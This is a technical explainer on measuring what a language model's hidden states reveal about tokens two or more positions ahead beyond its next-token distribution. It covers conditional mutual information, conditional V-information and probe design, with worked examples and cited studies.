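# Measuring what a language model's hidden state says about later tokens beyond its next-token prediction

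## What is measured, and why an ordinary future-token probe does not show it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Tokens are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. To produce a longer text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. Developers also train the network to predict one token ahead, adjusting its parameters until it gives high probability to the token that follows each position in a large body of text.

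Researchers can fit a small predictor to the numbers a trained model computes at one position and recover words two or more places ahead more often than chance would allow. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) starts from the premise that ordinary models hold a great deal of information about tokens beyond the next one. But the next-token probabilities are already a good guide to later tokens. Anyone who knows that the next word is "New" has a fair idea of the word after it. The measurement should therefore cover only the information about a later token that is present inside the network and missing from its next-token probabilities.

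### Hidden states, output distributions and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which adds something to the vector at every position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes two kinds of component that compute these additions. Attention modules carry information from one position to another, and small networks called multi-layer perceptrons transform the vector at each position separately. In a language model, attention carries information only forward, so the computation at a given position can use earlier tokens but not later ones.

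A *hidden state* is the vector at one layer and one position. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) searched the hidden states of GPT-J-6B for traces of later tokens. The model has 28 layers, so a 500-token text yields 14,000 hidden states, each containing 4,096 numbers.

After the last layer, a decoder converts the hidden state into one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary (50,400 of them in GPT-J-6B). Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to give the *output distribution*, the model's probabilities for the next token. Each token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for all tokens.

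The output distribution is the whole list of probabilities, and it can contain much more information than the top entry. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed this in *What do your logits know?* using three models that accept both images and text. They asked whether a certain object was in a picture, requested a one-word reply, and then tried to recover other facts about the picture from the logits. The logits for "Yes" and "No" mostly reflected things relevant to the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image. Using more of the highest logits, they could also recover an object's size and material when the question had mentioned neither. These experiments concern pictures rather than later tokens, but they suggest that a fair comparison has to account for the information in the whole output distribution, not just the model's best guess.

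A *probe* is a small predictor that researchers train on a language model's hidden states while the model stays fixed. Many probes consist of a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) followed by softmax. When the model has read up to position *t*, the next token is at *t* + 1. A future-token probe takes the hidden state at *t* and predicts the token at *t* + *k*, where *k* is at least 2.

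The question is whether the token *k* places ahead, for *k* of 2 or more, can be predicted better from the hidden state at position *t* than from the output distribution at *t*.

The model computes both the hidden state and the output distribution from the same preceding text, so neither can contain information about the future that the text lacks. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) makes this point about deterministic models in general. The measurement compares how much information about the later token each one preserves.

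### Counting in bits

Accuracy is a crude score for a probe because it ignores how confident the probe was. The usual alternative is a loss in bits. If a predictor gave probability *q* to the token that occurred, its loss on that token is −log₂ *q*. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and 0 for a probability of 1. If a predictor gives 0.9 to one word and 0.1 to another, its loss is about 0.15 bits when the first word occurs and 3.32 bits when the second does. The average of this loss over many examples is the *cross-entropy*, and training a probe usually means minimizing it.

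There is a floor beneath which the average cannot go. Write Y for the future token. A predictor with no information about the context does best by quoting the frequency of each token, and its average loss is then the *entropy* of Y:

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Two equally frequent words have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. If the predictor may also look at some other quantity Z, the lowest average loss it can reach is the conditional entropy H(Y | Z). The drop from one floor to the other is the *mutual information* between Y and Z:

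I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

An ordinary future-token probe estimates this quantity with the hidden state *h* in place of Z. Its gain over a predictor that uses only the token frequencies is an estimate of I(Y; *h*). Because that expression does not include the output distribution *p*, the probe's score cannot show what *h* contributes beyond *p*, however carefully the probe is trained.

The quantity that answers the question is the *conditional mutual information*:

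I(Y; *h* | *p*) = H(Y | *p*) − H(Y | *p*, *h*)

Here the starting point is a predictor that already has the output distribution and uses it as well as possible. The measurement is the further fall in loss when the predictor receives the hidden state too. The result is never negative, since an ideal predictor can always ignore an input, and it is zero exactly when the hidden state leaves the odds on Y unchanged for anyone who knows *p*. A simple identity ties the pieces together:

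I(Y; *h*, *p*) = I(Y; *p*) + I(Y; *h* | *p*)

The total information about the later token in the output distribution and the hidden state together is the information in the output distribution alone plus whatever the hidden state adds to it.

These definitions assume ideal predictors with unlimited computation, but real probes come from a restricted family. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses conditional V-information, a version of the quantity whose definition includes this restriction.

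### New York and San Diego

Two invented cases show how much I(Y; *h*) and I(Y; *h* | *p*) can differ. In both, each word counts as one token and the probe predicts the second word of a city's name, so *k* = 2.

Suppose that half of the contexts in a collection continue with "New York" and the other half with "Los Angeles", and that the model's output distribution puts all its probability on the correct first word in each context. The second word is "York" or "Angeles" equally often, so its entropy is 1 bit. A probe on the hidden state learns to distinguish the two kinds of context and predicts the second word perfectly, gaining the full bit. But a predictor given only the output distribution can also predict the second word perfectly, because the first word determines the second. The entropy of the second word given the output distribution, H(Y | *p*), is therefore already 0, and the hidden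 state adds 0 bits.

Pal and colleagues illustrate their method with an example of this kind. Given the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", the probe must find "York" in a hidden state from which the model is about to predict "New".

Now suppose that every context continues with "San", followed by "Diego" in half of the cases and "Francisco" in the other half. Suppose also that a middle-layer hidden state *h* differs between the two kinds of context. A probe on *h* again gains 1 bit. This time the output distribution *p* doesn't help predict the token after "San", because it puts all the probability on "San" in every context. H(Y | *p*) is 1 bit and H(Y | *p*, *h*) is 0, so the hidden state adds 1 bit.

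| | New York or Los Angeles | San Diego or San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with token frequencies only | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Loss with the hidden state | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Gain of an ordinary probe | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Loss with the output distribution | 1 − 1 = 0 bits | 1 − 0 = 1 bit |
| Loss with both | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| What the hidden state adds | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The ordinary probe's accuracy rises from 50 to 100 per cent in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart, even with more data or a larger probe. Telling them apart requires the comparison with the output distribution.

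Real text mixes such cases. If all four cities come up equally often, the second word has an entropy of 2 bits, and an ordinary probe gains all 2. The output distribution predicts "New" in a quarter of the contexts, "Los" in a quarter and "San" in half. Given that distribution, the second word is certain in the "New" and "Los" contexts and has 1 bit of entropy in the "San" contexts, which averages to 0.5 bits overall. So the output distribution accounts for 1.5 of the probe's 2 bits, and the hidden state adds the other 0.5, all of it in the "San" contexts. A small average on a large corpus may likewise hide a minority of positions where the hidden state adds a lot.

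### Why next-token training could produce the extra information

A network trained only to predict the next token can also carry information about later tokens in its hidden state. This may seem odd, because one might expect training to remove "Diego" from a state that only has to predict "San" at that step.

The explanation is attention. Training minimises the sum of the losses at all positions. When the model processes "San" and has to predict "Diego", its attention modules use the hidden states at earlier positions. If one of those states already distinguishes the two cities, the prediction improves, so training adjusts the computation at the earlier position to help the later one. The information is useful below the top of the network, because each attention module takes its input from the layer beneath it. Later positions can therefore use the lower and middle layers at an earlier position,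 but the last layer's output there goes only to the decoder.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this *pre-caching*, in which the model computes features that are irrelevant to the current prediction but useful for a later one. Their alternative explanation is *breadcrumbs*, in which the features that best serve the current prediction happen to be the ones that later positions need. They trained "myopic" models to distinguish the two. In these models, the loss at one position does not affect how the network learns to compute hidden states at earlier positions, so training does not reward pre-caching.

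The difference was large on an artificial task in which the input at each position was a random number and the target was occasionally a sum of sines of the ten preceding numbers. The sine of the current number was useful only for predicting targets at later positions. Ordinary two-layer transformers computed it at the current position anyway, but myopic ones mostly failed. When the sum was the target 30 per cent of the time, the myopic model's error was 1.03, compared with 0.003 for the ordinary model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

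The effect was smaller in natural language. A small GPT-2 model reached a cross-entropy of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version with no access to earlier positions reached 5.33. Most of the value of earlier hidden states thus came without any training pressure to prepare for later tokens. Wu and colleagues also found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters they tested. But small models can also show a larger gap. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny transformers on children's stories and got 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training.

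Rofin and colleagues add another route, *circuit sharing*. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so a feature it learns because it is useful at some positions will also appear at others where it is not. They also studied a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Some squares make no difference to which moves are legal next, so a perfect next-move predictor could ignore them. Probes could still recover the contents of those squares from the hidden states, though less well than the contents of squares that did matter. This is close to the San Diego case, since such a square may well affect the move after next, but it does not measure the same thing because the probes predicted squares rather than later moves.

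Breadcrumbs can still add information, because a feature that the model computes for the next token can carry information about later tokens that the output distribution lacks. For example, to choose between "a" and "an", a model needs some estimate of the word that follows the article. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that a probe can predict that word from late layers at the position where the model makes this choice. The output distribution may show only that "an" is coming. If the hidden state also separates "apple" from "orange", it adds information through a feature that the model needed for its next-token prediction.

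Some evidence nevertheless suggests a large overlap. In Gemma 2, a language model from Google, Rofin and colleagues compared features that mainly affect the next prediction with features that mainly affect later ones. Linear maps trained to predict up to five tokens ahead relied more on the first kind, which the researchers took as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. Much of what an ordinary future-token probe picks up therefore probably affects the output distribution too, but only a conditional measurement can show how much.

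### Added information is not a plan

Suppose the measurement is 1 bit for "Diego" against "Francisco". The context may have mentioned the Mexican border a sentence earlier, and the hidden state may simply carry that fact along. A predictor can infer "Diego" from the border even if the model has not selected the word or compared it with another. *Before the Choice* therefore requires separate evidence that information about a possible future is present, that a computation constructs it, and that it influences what the model does. Testing whether later positions use the extra bit requires experiments that alter the hidden state and observe the output.

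A result of zero also applies only to the instrument and the cases that the researcher tried, as Sion points out. If a linear probe detects nothing in layer 12, a different probe might still detect something there, or the same probe might detect something in layer 8.

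## Choosing the quantity: conditional mutual information or conditional V-information

In the San Diego example, the hidden state added 1 bit because the output distribution was exactly the same in both kinds of context. A trained model is unlikely to produce two identical distributions. Suppose it gives "San" a probability of 0.980 when the context points to San Diego and 0.981 when it points to San Francisco. Conditional mutual information assumes an ideal predictor, which can use that difference of 0.001 to tell the cities apart. H(Y | *p*) then drops from 1 bit to 0, so the hidden state adds nothing.

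For almost any language model, the conditional mutual information I(Y; *h* | *p*) between later tokens Y and the hidden state *h*, given the next-token prediction *p*, is close to zero for reasons unrelated to what the model has computed about later tokens. This makes it a poor measure here, although it is the natural way to formalize the question. Conditional V-information avoids the problem by limiting the predictor, but its value is harder to interpret.

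### Why Shannon's quantity is almost always zero

The *prefix* is the text up to and including position *t*. A language model computes both *h* and *p* from the prefix, with no randomness along the way. Suppose that no two prefixes produce exactly the same output distribution. Then *p* identifies the prefix, at least for a predictor with an unlimited lookup table, and anyone who knows the prefix can run the model and obtain *h*. A predictor that already has *p* therefore gains nothing from *h*:

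H(Y | *p*, *h*) = H(Y | *p*), so I(Y; *h* | *p*) = 0

This holds for every layer and every distance *k*. The conditional mutual information would be zero whether the hidden state encoded the model's next fifty words or contained no information about them. It can be positive only if at least two prefixes have exactly the same output distribution but different probabilities for the later token.

One can check whether real models give each prefix its own distribution by working backwards from the log-probabilities to the final hidden state, and from there to the text.

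### From the log-probabilities to the final hidden state

A transformer normalises the last layer's vector, which fixes its overall scale, before passing it to the decoder. Call the normalised vector *g* and let it contain *d* numbers. The decoder multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix* W, which has one row for each of the *v* tokens in the vocabulary and *d* columns. The logits are therefore W*g*, and the log-probability of token *i* is

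log *p*ᵢ = (W*g*)ᵢ − *c*

where *c* is the constant that all tokens share. Subtracting the average log-probability over the vocabulary removes it:

log *p*ᵢ − mean(log *p*) = (W̃*g*)ᵢ

Here W̃ is W after subtracting from each column that column's mean. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, use the same operation, the centred log-ratio transform, to undo softmax. It shows that the centred log-probabilities, *z*, are a linear function of the final state. If the columns of W̃ are linearly independent, so that the matrix has *full column rank*, ordinary least squares inverts the function exactly:

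*g* = (W̃ᵀW̃)⁻¹W̃ᵀ*z*

If the decoder also adds a constant vector to the logits, one subtracts its centred version from *z* first.

In a small example with three tokens, the final state is the single number *g* = 1 and W has the entries 2, 1 and 0, so the logits are also 2, 1 and 0. The natural log-probabilities are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, and subtracting their mean leaves 1, 0 and −1. These values equal *g* times the centred column of W, which is also 1, 0 and −1, so *g* must be 1. If the entries of W were all 1, every value of *g* would give each token a probability of one third, and *g* could not be recovered from the output. Recovery fails only along directions like this, in which moving the final state changes every logit by the same amount.

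Such directions should be rare, because W has far more rows than columns. For GPT-J-6B, there are 50,400 equations in 4,096 unknowns. Measurements on real models support this. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) collected logit vectors for many random prompts and counted how many dimensions the vectors spanned. The count can reach *d* only if W has full column rank and the final states vary in all *d* dimensions. In five of six open models it came within one of *d*, for example 2,047 out of 2,048 for Pythia-1.4B and 8,192 out of 8,192 for LLaMA 65B. These counts concern W, and the rank of the centred matrix W̃ can be lower by at most one. Finlayson and colleagues applied the same idea to gpt-3.5-turbo, whose hidden size OpenAI had not published, and estimated 4,096. Both groups worked from model outputs, but someone training probes has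 W and can compute the rank of W̃ directly.

The sixth model, GPT-2 Small, has 768 dimensions, but Carlini and colleagues counted 757. When they ran it at higher numerical precision, they found all 768 in use, though about a dozen were much weaker than the rest. An ideal predictor could recover those weak directions from the output distribution, but rounding would hide them from a predictor with limited precision. Small errors have a limited effect in better-conditioned models. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) added random noise to the logits of a 64-dimensional toy model and found that the error in the reconstructed unembedding matrix grew only in proportion to the noise.

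Recovery also doesn't require the full vocabulary. Log-probabilities for slightly more than *d* tokens are normally enough, as Carlini and colleagues point out for logits. A list of the top 20 tokens is far too short, and so were the lists that Fedzechkina and colleagues gave their linear probes, which contained two to fifteen logits per layer. A shortened list can therefore lose information even when the complete distribution retains all of it.

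At the top of the network, *g* is a linear function of the log-probabilities, so any affine probe on *g* is also an affine probe on the log-probabilities. Adding *g* to a baseline that consists of all the log-probabilities therefore cannot help an affine probe at any distance *k*, just as it cannot help an ideal one. The vector before normalisation is slightly different because it also has a length, which normalisation discards.

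### From the final hidden state to the text

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts almost never end in the same final state, even though many parts of a transformer merge different inputs. Normalisation, for instance, gives the same result for a vector and for twice that vector, apart from a tiny correction term.

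The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states at the last token as a function of the model's parameters. This function is *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness, because the operations in a standard transformer are. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. This one is not zero everywhere, because some parameters give the two prompts different states. A model whose initial parameters are drawn from a continuous distribution therefore gives them different states with probability one. The proof then shows that a gradient descent step cannot concentrate such a distribution on a set of measure zero, so this remains true after training.

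The theorem covers prompts up to a fixed length and parameters trained by full or mini-batch gradient descent, but not parameters chosen by hand. For example, if someone gives two tokens identical embeddings, prompts that differ only in those tokens end in the same state. Real models use rounded arithmetic, and developers often train them with other optimisers, so the experiments matter too. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any of the models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and found no matches among more than 343 billion pairs per model. They found none after compressing the weights to 4 bits either.

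The result depends on the inputs being sequences of tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise treats language models as non-invertible for arbitrary input vectors but invertible when the inputs are real tokens.

The log-probabilities determine the normalised final state. That state determines the prefix, because the measure-zero argument also applies after normalisation, and the prefix determines the hidden state at every layer. So in exact arithmetic, I(Y; *h* | *p*) is zero for practically every trained transformer.

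*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) describes a theoretical exception in which the hidden state has two parts, and only the first affects the next-token probabilities. Such a model can predict the next token perfectly, but its output is not enough to predict later tokens if they depend on the second part. This requires the unembedding matrix W to cancel the second part exactly, so the weak directions in GPT-2 Small are a more realistic version. In some artificial processes, even an ideal observer can hold different beliefs that imply the same next-token probabilities, which makes those processes useful for testing.

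Rounding can also make the Shannon quantity positive, because the output distributions of two prefixes may become identical when rounded to 16 bits. The value then depends on the number format, and running the same model in 32 bits would lower it.

### Information that someone can use

In practice, no lookup table from output distributions to texts exists, and recovering the text takes substantial computation even from hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt exactly, but it needs the hidden states at every position and runs the model on candidate tokens until one matches. It took an average of 28 seconds to recover a 20-token prompt from GPT-2 Small. They leave an efficient method that uses only the last state to future work. Others have trained networks to reconstruct text from next-token probabilities, but they report that the results are approximate.

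In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) address a similar gap between the information a message contains and the information a reader can use. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is almost useless to anyone else. To account for this, they fix the set of allowed predictors before measuring information.

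A *predictive family*, V, is a set of functions that each take an input, or a null symbol for no input, and return a probability distribution over Y. The only condition on V is *optional ignorance*, which means that for any distribution some member can return, V also contains a member that returns it whatever the input. Affine maps followed by softmax satisfy this condition because setting the matrix to zero makes the output depend only on the constant vector, which can be chosen to give the required distribution.

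The *V-entropy* is the lowest average loss that members of V can reach:

H_V(Y | Z) = inf over *f* in V of E[−log₂ *f*(Z)(Y)]

Here *f*(Z)(Y) is the probability that *f* gives to the token that occurs, E is the average over examples, and "inf" is the greatest lower bound, which V's members may approach without reaching. *V-information* is the drop in V-entropy when the predictor receives Z:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

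The notation uses an arrow because the quantity, unlike mutual information, can change when Z and Y swap roles. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard.

If V contains every possible function, these definitions reduce to Shannon's. Other choices of V give familiar statistics. For example, if each predictor in V outputs a Gaussian with fixed variance centered on a linear prediction, V-information is the *R*² of linear regression multiplied by the total variance of Y.

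### Adding a baseline

Xu and colleagues defined V-information for a single input. Extending their null symbol to several inputs would require a separate condition for every subset of inputs that might be missing. Hewitt and colleagues replaced the null symbol with an arbitrary constant and restated optional ignorance. Under their version, if some inputs to a member of V are held at fixed values, V must also contain a member that gives the same predictions however those inputs vary. A trainable network satisfies this by setting the weights on the unwanted inputs to zero. A network whose first layer mixes the inputs with frozen random weights does not, because it cannot remove one input from the mixture.

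Conditional V-information is then

I_V(*h* → Y | *p*) = H_V(Y | *p*) − H_V(Y | *p*, *h*)

with the same family V in both terms. In practice a researcher estimates each term with the loss of a trained probe.

Comparing this with Shannon's version shows where the number comes from. The average loss of any predictor equals the true conditional entropy plus a penalty, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities and the predictor's. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and it is never negative. Write ε(*p*) for the smallest penalty within V when the input is *p*, and ε(*p*, *h*) for the smallest when the input is both. Then

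I_V(*h* → Y | *p*) = I(Y; *h* | *p*) + ε(*p*) − ε(*p*, *h*)

In a real transformer the first term on the right is close to zero, so nearly all of a measured value must come from the other two terms. The best predictor in V predicts less accurately from the output distribution than an ideal predictor could, and adding the hidden state closes part of that gap.

Researchers have debated whether a similar point undermines ordinary probing. According to Hewitt and colleagues, Pimentel and others held that probes should estimate mutual information, and concluded that probing is not meaningful because a model's representation of a sentence can never have more mutual information with a label than the sentence itself has. Hewitt and colleagues conclude instead that mutual information is the wrong target. Their example is a code that assigns a unique integer to every sentence. It has as much mutual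 information with any property of the sentence as the vectors of BERT, an early transformer, but nobody would find it as useful. Their reply is persuasive for future tokens, since a quantity that is zero for every model cannot distinguish one model from another. But it changes the question from what the output distribution lacks to what a certain kind of predictor cannot extract from it.

### Properties that carry over and properties that do not

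Like conditional mutual information, conditional V-information is never negative, because optional ignorance lets the predictors disregard *h*. This holds for the best predictors in V on the full population, but an estimate from probes trained on a limited sample can still be negative. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the sampling error that is tighter for simpler families of predictors.

Enlarging V never raises a V-entropy, because the larger family still contains the old predictors, but it can raise or lower V-information. Without a baseline, V-information usually rises, because most families can already match the token frequencies, so H_V(Y) stays fixed while H_V(Y | Z) falls. With a baseline, both terms can fall. Their difference shrinks if the stronger predictors mainly make better use of *p*, and grows if they mainly make better use of *h*.

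Processing data can increase V-information but not mutual information, which obeys the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues note that decrypting a message creates V-information for a reader who cannot break the code, and the layers of a neural network may create it too. Hewitt and colleagues trained affine probes to tell positive from negative sentences using RoBERTa, a transformer that reads text in both directions. The loss was 0.645 bits on the first layer, 0.462 on the seventh and 0.583 on the twelfth. Each layer receives only what the previous one computed, so the middle layers had made the sentiment easier for the probes to read and the later ones had made it harder again.

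Conditional mutual information is zero whenever Y and *h* are independent given *p*. Conditional V-information has a weaker guarantee, and this is the property most likely to mislead. Hewitt and colleagues prove that conditional V-information is zero if Y and the baseline, taken together, are independent of *h*. A hidden state and an output distribution computed from the same text do not meet that condition, so a hidden state that adds nothing new is not guaranteed to score zero.

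### A bit that depends on the probe

For example, suppose a text reports two witnesses' yes-or-no answers, and a later token Y is "disagree" if the answers differ and "agree" if they match. Let A and B be the two answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The answers are independent, and yes and no are equally likely. Suppose the baseline contains A and B as two separate numbers, and the hidden state contains A XOR B, which is 1 when Y is "disagree" and 0 when Y is "agree".

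An affine probe on the baseline computes a score *s* = *a*A + *b*B + *c* and predicts "disagree" more strongly as the score rises. It needs high scores for the mixed cases (1, 0) and (0, 1), and low scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But for any *a*, *b* and *c*, the scores of the mixed cases have the same sum as the scores of the matching cases. Any gains on some cases therefore come with equal or larger losses on others, so the probe does best by giving both words a probability of 1/2 every time, which gives a loss of 1 bit. When the probe also receives the hidden state, it can put a large weight on that one number and bring its loss arbitrarily close to 0, so the conditional V-information is 1 bit.

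The conditional mutual information is 0 because A and B already determine Y. A probe with one hidden layer also gives 0, because it needs only two hidden units to compute A XOR B as max(0, A − B) + max(0, B − A).

| Predictors | Loss with the baseline | Loss with the baseline and hidden state | What the hidden state adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine maps with softmax | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Networks with one hidden layer | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
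| All functions (Shannon) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Y is independent of the hidden state once A and B are known, but the affine measurement still gives a full bit. This is because the model has already compared the two answers and stored the result, and the probe could not make that comparison itself.

A stronger probe can also raise the value. Suppose the baseline is irrelevant and the hidden state stores A and B separately, with Y as before. The conditional V-information is then 0 bits for affine probes and 1 bit for networks with one hidden layer. Any reported value therefore needs to be accompanied by its predictive family.

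### Three readings of a positive value

A positive conditional V-information can mean that the hidden state holds **new content**, as in the original San Diego example, where the value would be 1 bit for any family able to read the feature in *h*. That example relies on two contexts having equal next-token probabilities, which practically never happens with exact probabilities from a trained model. A researcher can still make a meaningful claim that the hidden state adds information to a specified coarser baseline, such as the probabilities rounded to three decimals or only the top 20. Rounding to two decimals, for example, makes 0.980 and 0.981 equal and restores the 1 bit in the San Diego example.

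The witness example shows that the value can instead reflect a more accessible format, since the baseline contains everything the predictor needs but in a form that V cannot use. Restricting V to affine maps also does not determine how finely the probe can distinguish baseline values. If 0.980 and 0.981 were the only two values in the data, an affine probe with a very large weight could separate them perfectly. This is harder in real text, because the probability of "San" varies for many reasons unrelated to the city and no single threshold sorts the contexts. The definition of V can also cap the size of the weights, and the capped family still satisfies optional ignorance as long as the constant vector remains free.

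Finally, the hidden state may contain **information that is useful only in combination with the baseline**. Suppose a sentence begins "The shop is" and continues with either "now" or "not", followed by "open" or "closed". The hidden state shows whether the shop is open, and the output distribution shows whether "now" or "not" comes next. If all four combinations are equally likely, neither source alone helps predict the last word, because an open shop may be "now open" or "not closed", but together they determine it. Here I(Y; *h*) is 0 bits and I(Y; *h* | *p*) is 1 bit, so the conditional quantity can exceed the gain of an ordinary probe.

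*Partial information decomposition* gives this effect a name. It divides the information that *h* and *p* together provide about Y into four non-negative parts: a redundant part R that either source provides, parts U_h and U_p that only one source provides, and a synergistic part S that requires both. The Shannon quantities are then sums of these parts:

I(Y; *h*) = R + U_h

I(Y; *p*) = R + U_p

I(Y; *h* | *p*) = U_h + S

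Conditioning on the output distribution removes the redundant part, as intended, but adds the synergistic part. Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so separating U_h from S requires a definition of redundancy, of which there are several competing ones. The difference I(Y; *h* | *p*) − I(Y; *h*) equals S − R and can be computed without one. If it is positive, some of the added information must be synergistic.

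In the shop example, an affine probe would miss the synergy because the last word is again an XOR of two bits. But affine probes can detect other kinds of synergy. Let Y and N be independent random bits, let the baseline contain the sum Y + N, and let the hidden state contain N. The baseline alone leaves Y uncertain only when the sum is 1, which happens half the time, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. An affine probe with both inputs can subtract N and recover Y exactly. The hidden state therefore adds 0.5 bits even though it is independent of Y. It only helps the probe remove noise from the baseline, so it would be misleading to describe those 0.5 bits as information the hidden state has about the future token.

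Varying V helps separate these readings. If the added information disappears when the probe gains a hidden layer, as it does with the two witnesses, accessible format was the explanation. If it remains, the format is not simple enough for that probe to account for the difference, but a larger network might. No series of larger probes can establish new content relative to the exact probabilities, because the argument about prefixes implies that the added information should fall to zero given enough data and computation.

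How much this matters depends on the purpose of the measurement. If the purpose is to learn whether the model has done computation that makes a later token easier to predict, then finding the information in an accessible format is a real result, and comparing the two answers counts as such computation. But if the measurement is meant to show that the output distribution lacks the information, the same bit is a false positive.

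Hewitt and colleagues take no position on the correct family and advise choosing it for reasons outside the theory. They use affine maps with softmax throughout. For the hidden state there is a reasonable case for that choice, because the attention modules that use it at later positions begin by multiplying it by matrices. The argument does not carry over to the baseline. Later positions in the model never receive the output distribution, only the token that a program picked from it or that the text supplied, so the model's structure provides no reason to restrict the probe to affine functions of *p*. The definition allows a family that treats the two inputs differently:

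*f*(*p*, *h*) = softmax(A*h* + *m*(*p*))

where A is a matrix and *m* is a small neural network with its own trainable output layer. This family satisfies optional ignorance for both inputs. In the witness example *m* can compute the XOR from the baseline, and the false bit disappears, while the hidden state still has to offer its information in a form that a linear map can read.

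## Choosing the token to predict and the baseline to condition on

Besides the predictive family, a researcher who measures I_V(*h* → Y | *p*) has to choose the target Y and the baseline. Y can be the token that a human author wrote *k* places later or the token that the model itself would have put there. The baseline can be the output distribution *p*, a shortened version of it, or *p* together with part of the text. The same hidden state can add a third of a bit of information about Y under one combination of target and baseline and none under another.

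### Human text or the model's own

The target that takes the least compute is the token at position *t* + *k* of an existing document, because a single run of the model yields the hidden states and output distributions for every position, and the document already contains the target tokens. This target measures how well the hidden state predicts the document's text, including text that the model would not have written. For example, if the model assigns a high probability to "New York" but the document says "Los Angeles", the target is "Angeles", and a hidden state that perfectly encodes "York" is scored as wrong.

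Testing for information about what the model will write requires the model's own continuations as targets. These can be generated by *greedy decoding*, which appends the most probable token at each step. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses this target for passages from the Pile, a large text collection, with token frequencies as the baseline. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the prefix fixes every later token. The next token is the one with the highest probability in *p*, so a baseline that includes *p* already determines it. An ideal predictor given the whole prefix could reach a loss of 0, and any remaining loss reflects information that the hidden state lacks or the probe cannot read.

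Greedy decoding also hides near-ties. If the model gives "New" a probability of 0.51 and "Los" 0.49, greedy decoding always produces "New York", so the second word looks certain even though "Angeles" was almost as likely.

In a sampled continuation, the program draws the next token at random according to *p*. The draw happens after the model has finished its computation at *t*, so no hidden state at *t* can anticipate it. Write X for the next token and take *k* = 2. Then

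H(Y | prefix) = I(X; Y | prefix) + H(Y | prefix, X)

No probe on *h* can have an average loss below this sum, because *h* is a function of the prefix. If "New" and "Los" each have a probability of one half, the whole bit of uncertainty about the second word comes from the draw of X. If "San" is certain and the model then gives "Diego" and "Francisco" equal probabilities, the whole bit comes from the later draw. In both cases, a probe's average loss is at least 1 bit, whatever the model has computed.

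*EAGLE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this limit in a small draft network that guesses several tokens ahead for a large model to check. After "I", the large model may sample "am" or "always", and its next hidden state depends on which. *EAGLE* therefore gives the draft network the sampled token as well as the hidden states. With Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, using hidden states alone made generation 1.9 times as fast, and adding the sampled token made it 2.8 times as fast. Adding only the earlier tokens, without the newly sampled one, helped only modestly.

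Those tests used greedy decoding, where the hidden state already determines the next token. An ideal draft network would gain nothing from seeing that token, so the improvement must come from the limits of the small draft network. The actual next token can therefore strengthen a baseline for a restricted probe even when it contains no new information.

### Predicting a later distribution

A single token is a noisy target. Pal and colleagues instead trained some of their probes to match the *later output distribution*, the probabilities *q* that the model assigns at position *t* + *k* once it has read the tokens before it. The loss of a predictor *f* is then

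−Σ *q*(y) log₂ *f*(y)

This is the average loss of *f* on tokens drawn from *q*. Using it instead of the loss on a single final token sampled from *q* removes the noise from sampling that token, without changing the expected difference between two probes.

The tokens between the prefix and the predicted token can come from the document, greedy decoding or sampling. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out that predictions beyond the next token depend on both the prefix and the model's own outputs along the way. For *k* = 2, a researcher can remove the dependence on a single sampled token by running the model on every plausible next token *x* and averaging the resulting distributions with weights *p*(*x*). This gives the model's two-step forecast, whose average entropy is the floor H(Y | prefix) for sampled continuations.

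Some researchers keep only positions where the model's top guess matches the document, so that the document and the greedy continuation agree there. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* requires a match on both the article and the word after it, so it selects examples partly by the target itself. Such filters favour easy positions, so a value measured on them does not describe ordinary text. In Pal and colleagues' results, the best method predicted the token two ahead with 26 per cent accuracy when the model's confidence in its next token was below 30 per cent, and with 95 per cent accuracy when it was above 90 per cent.

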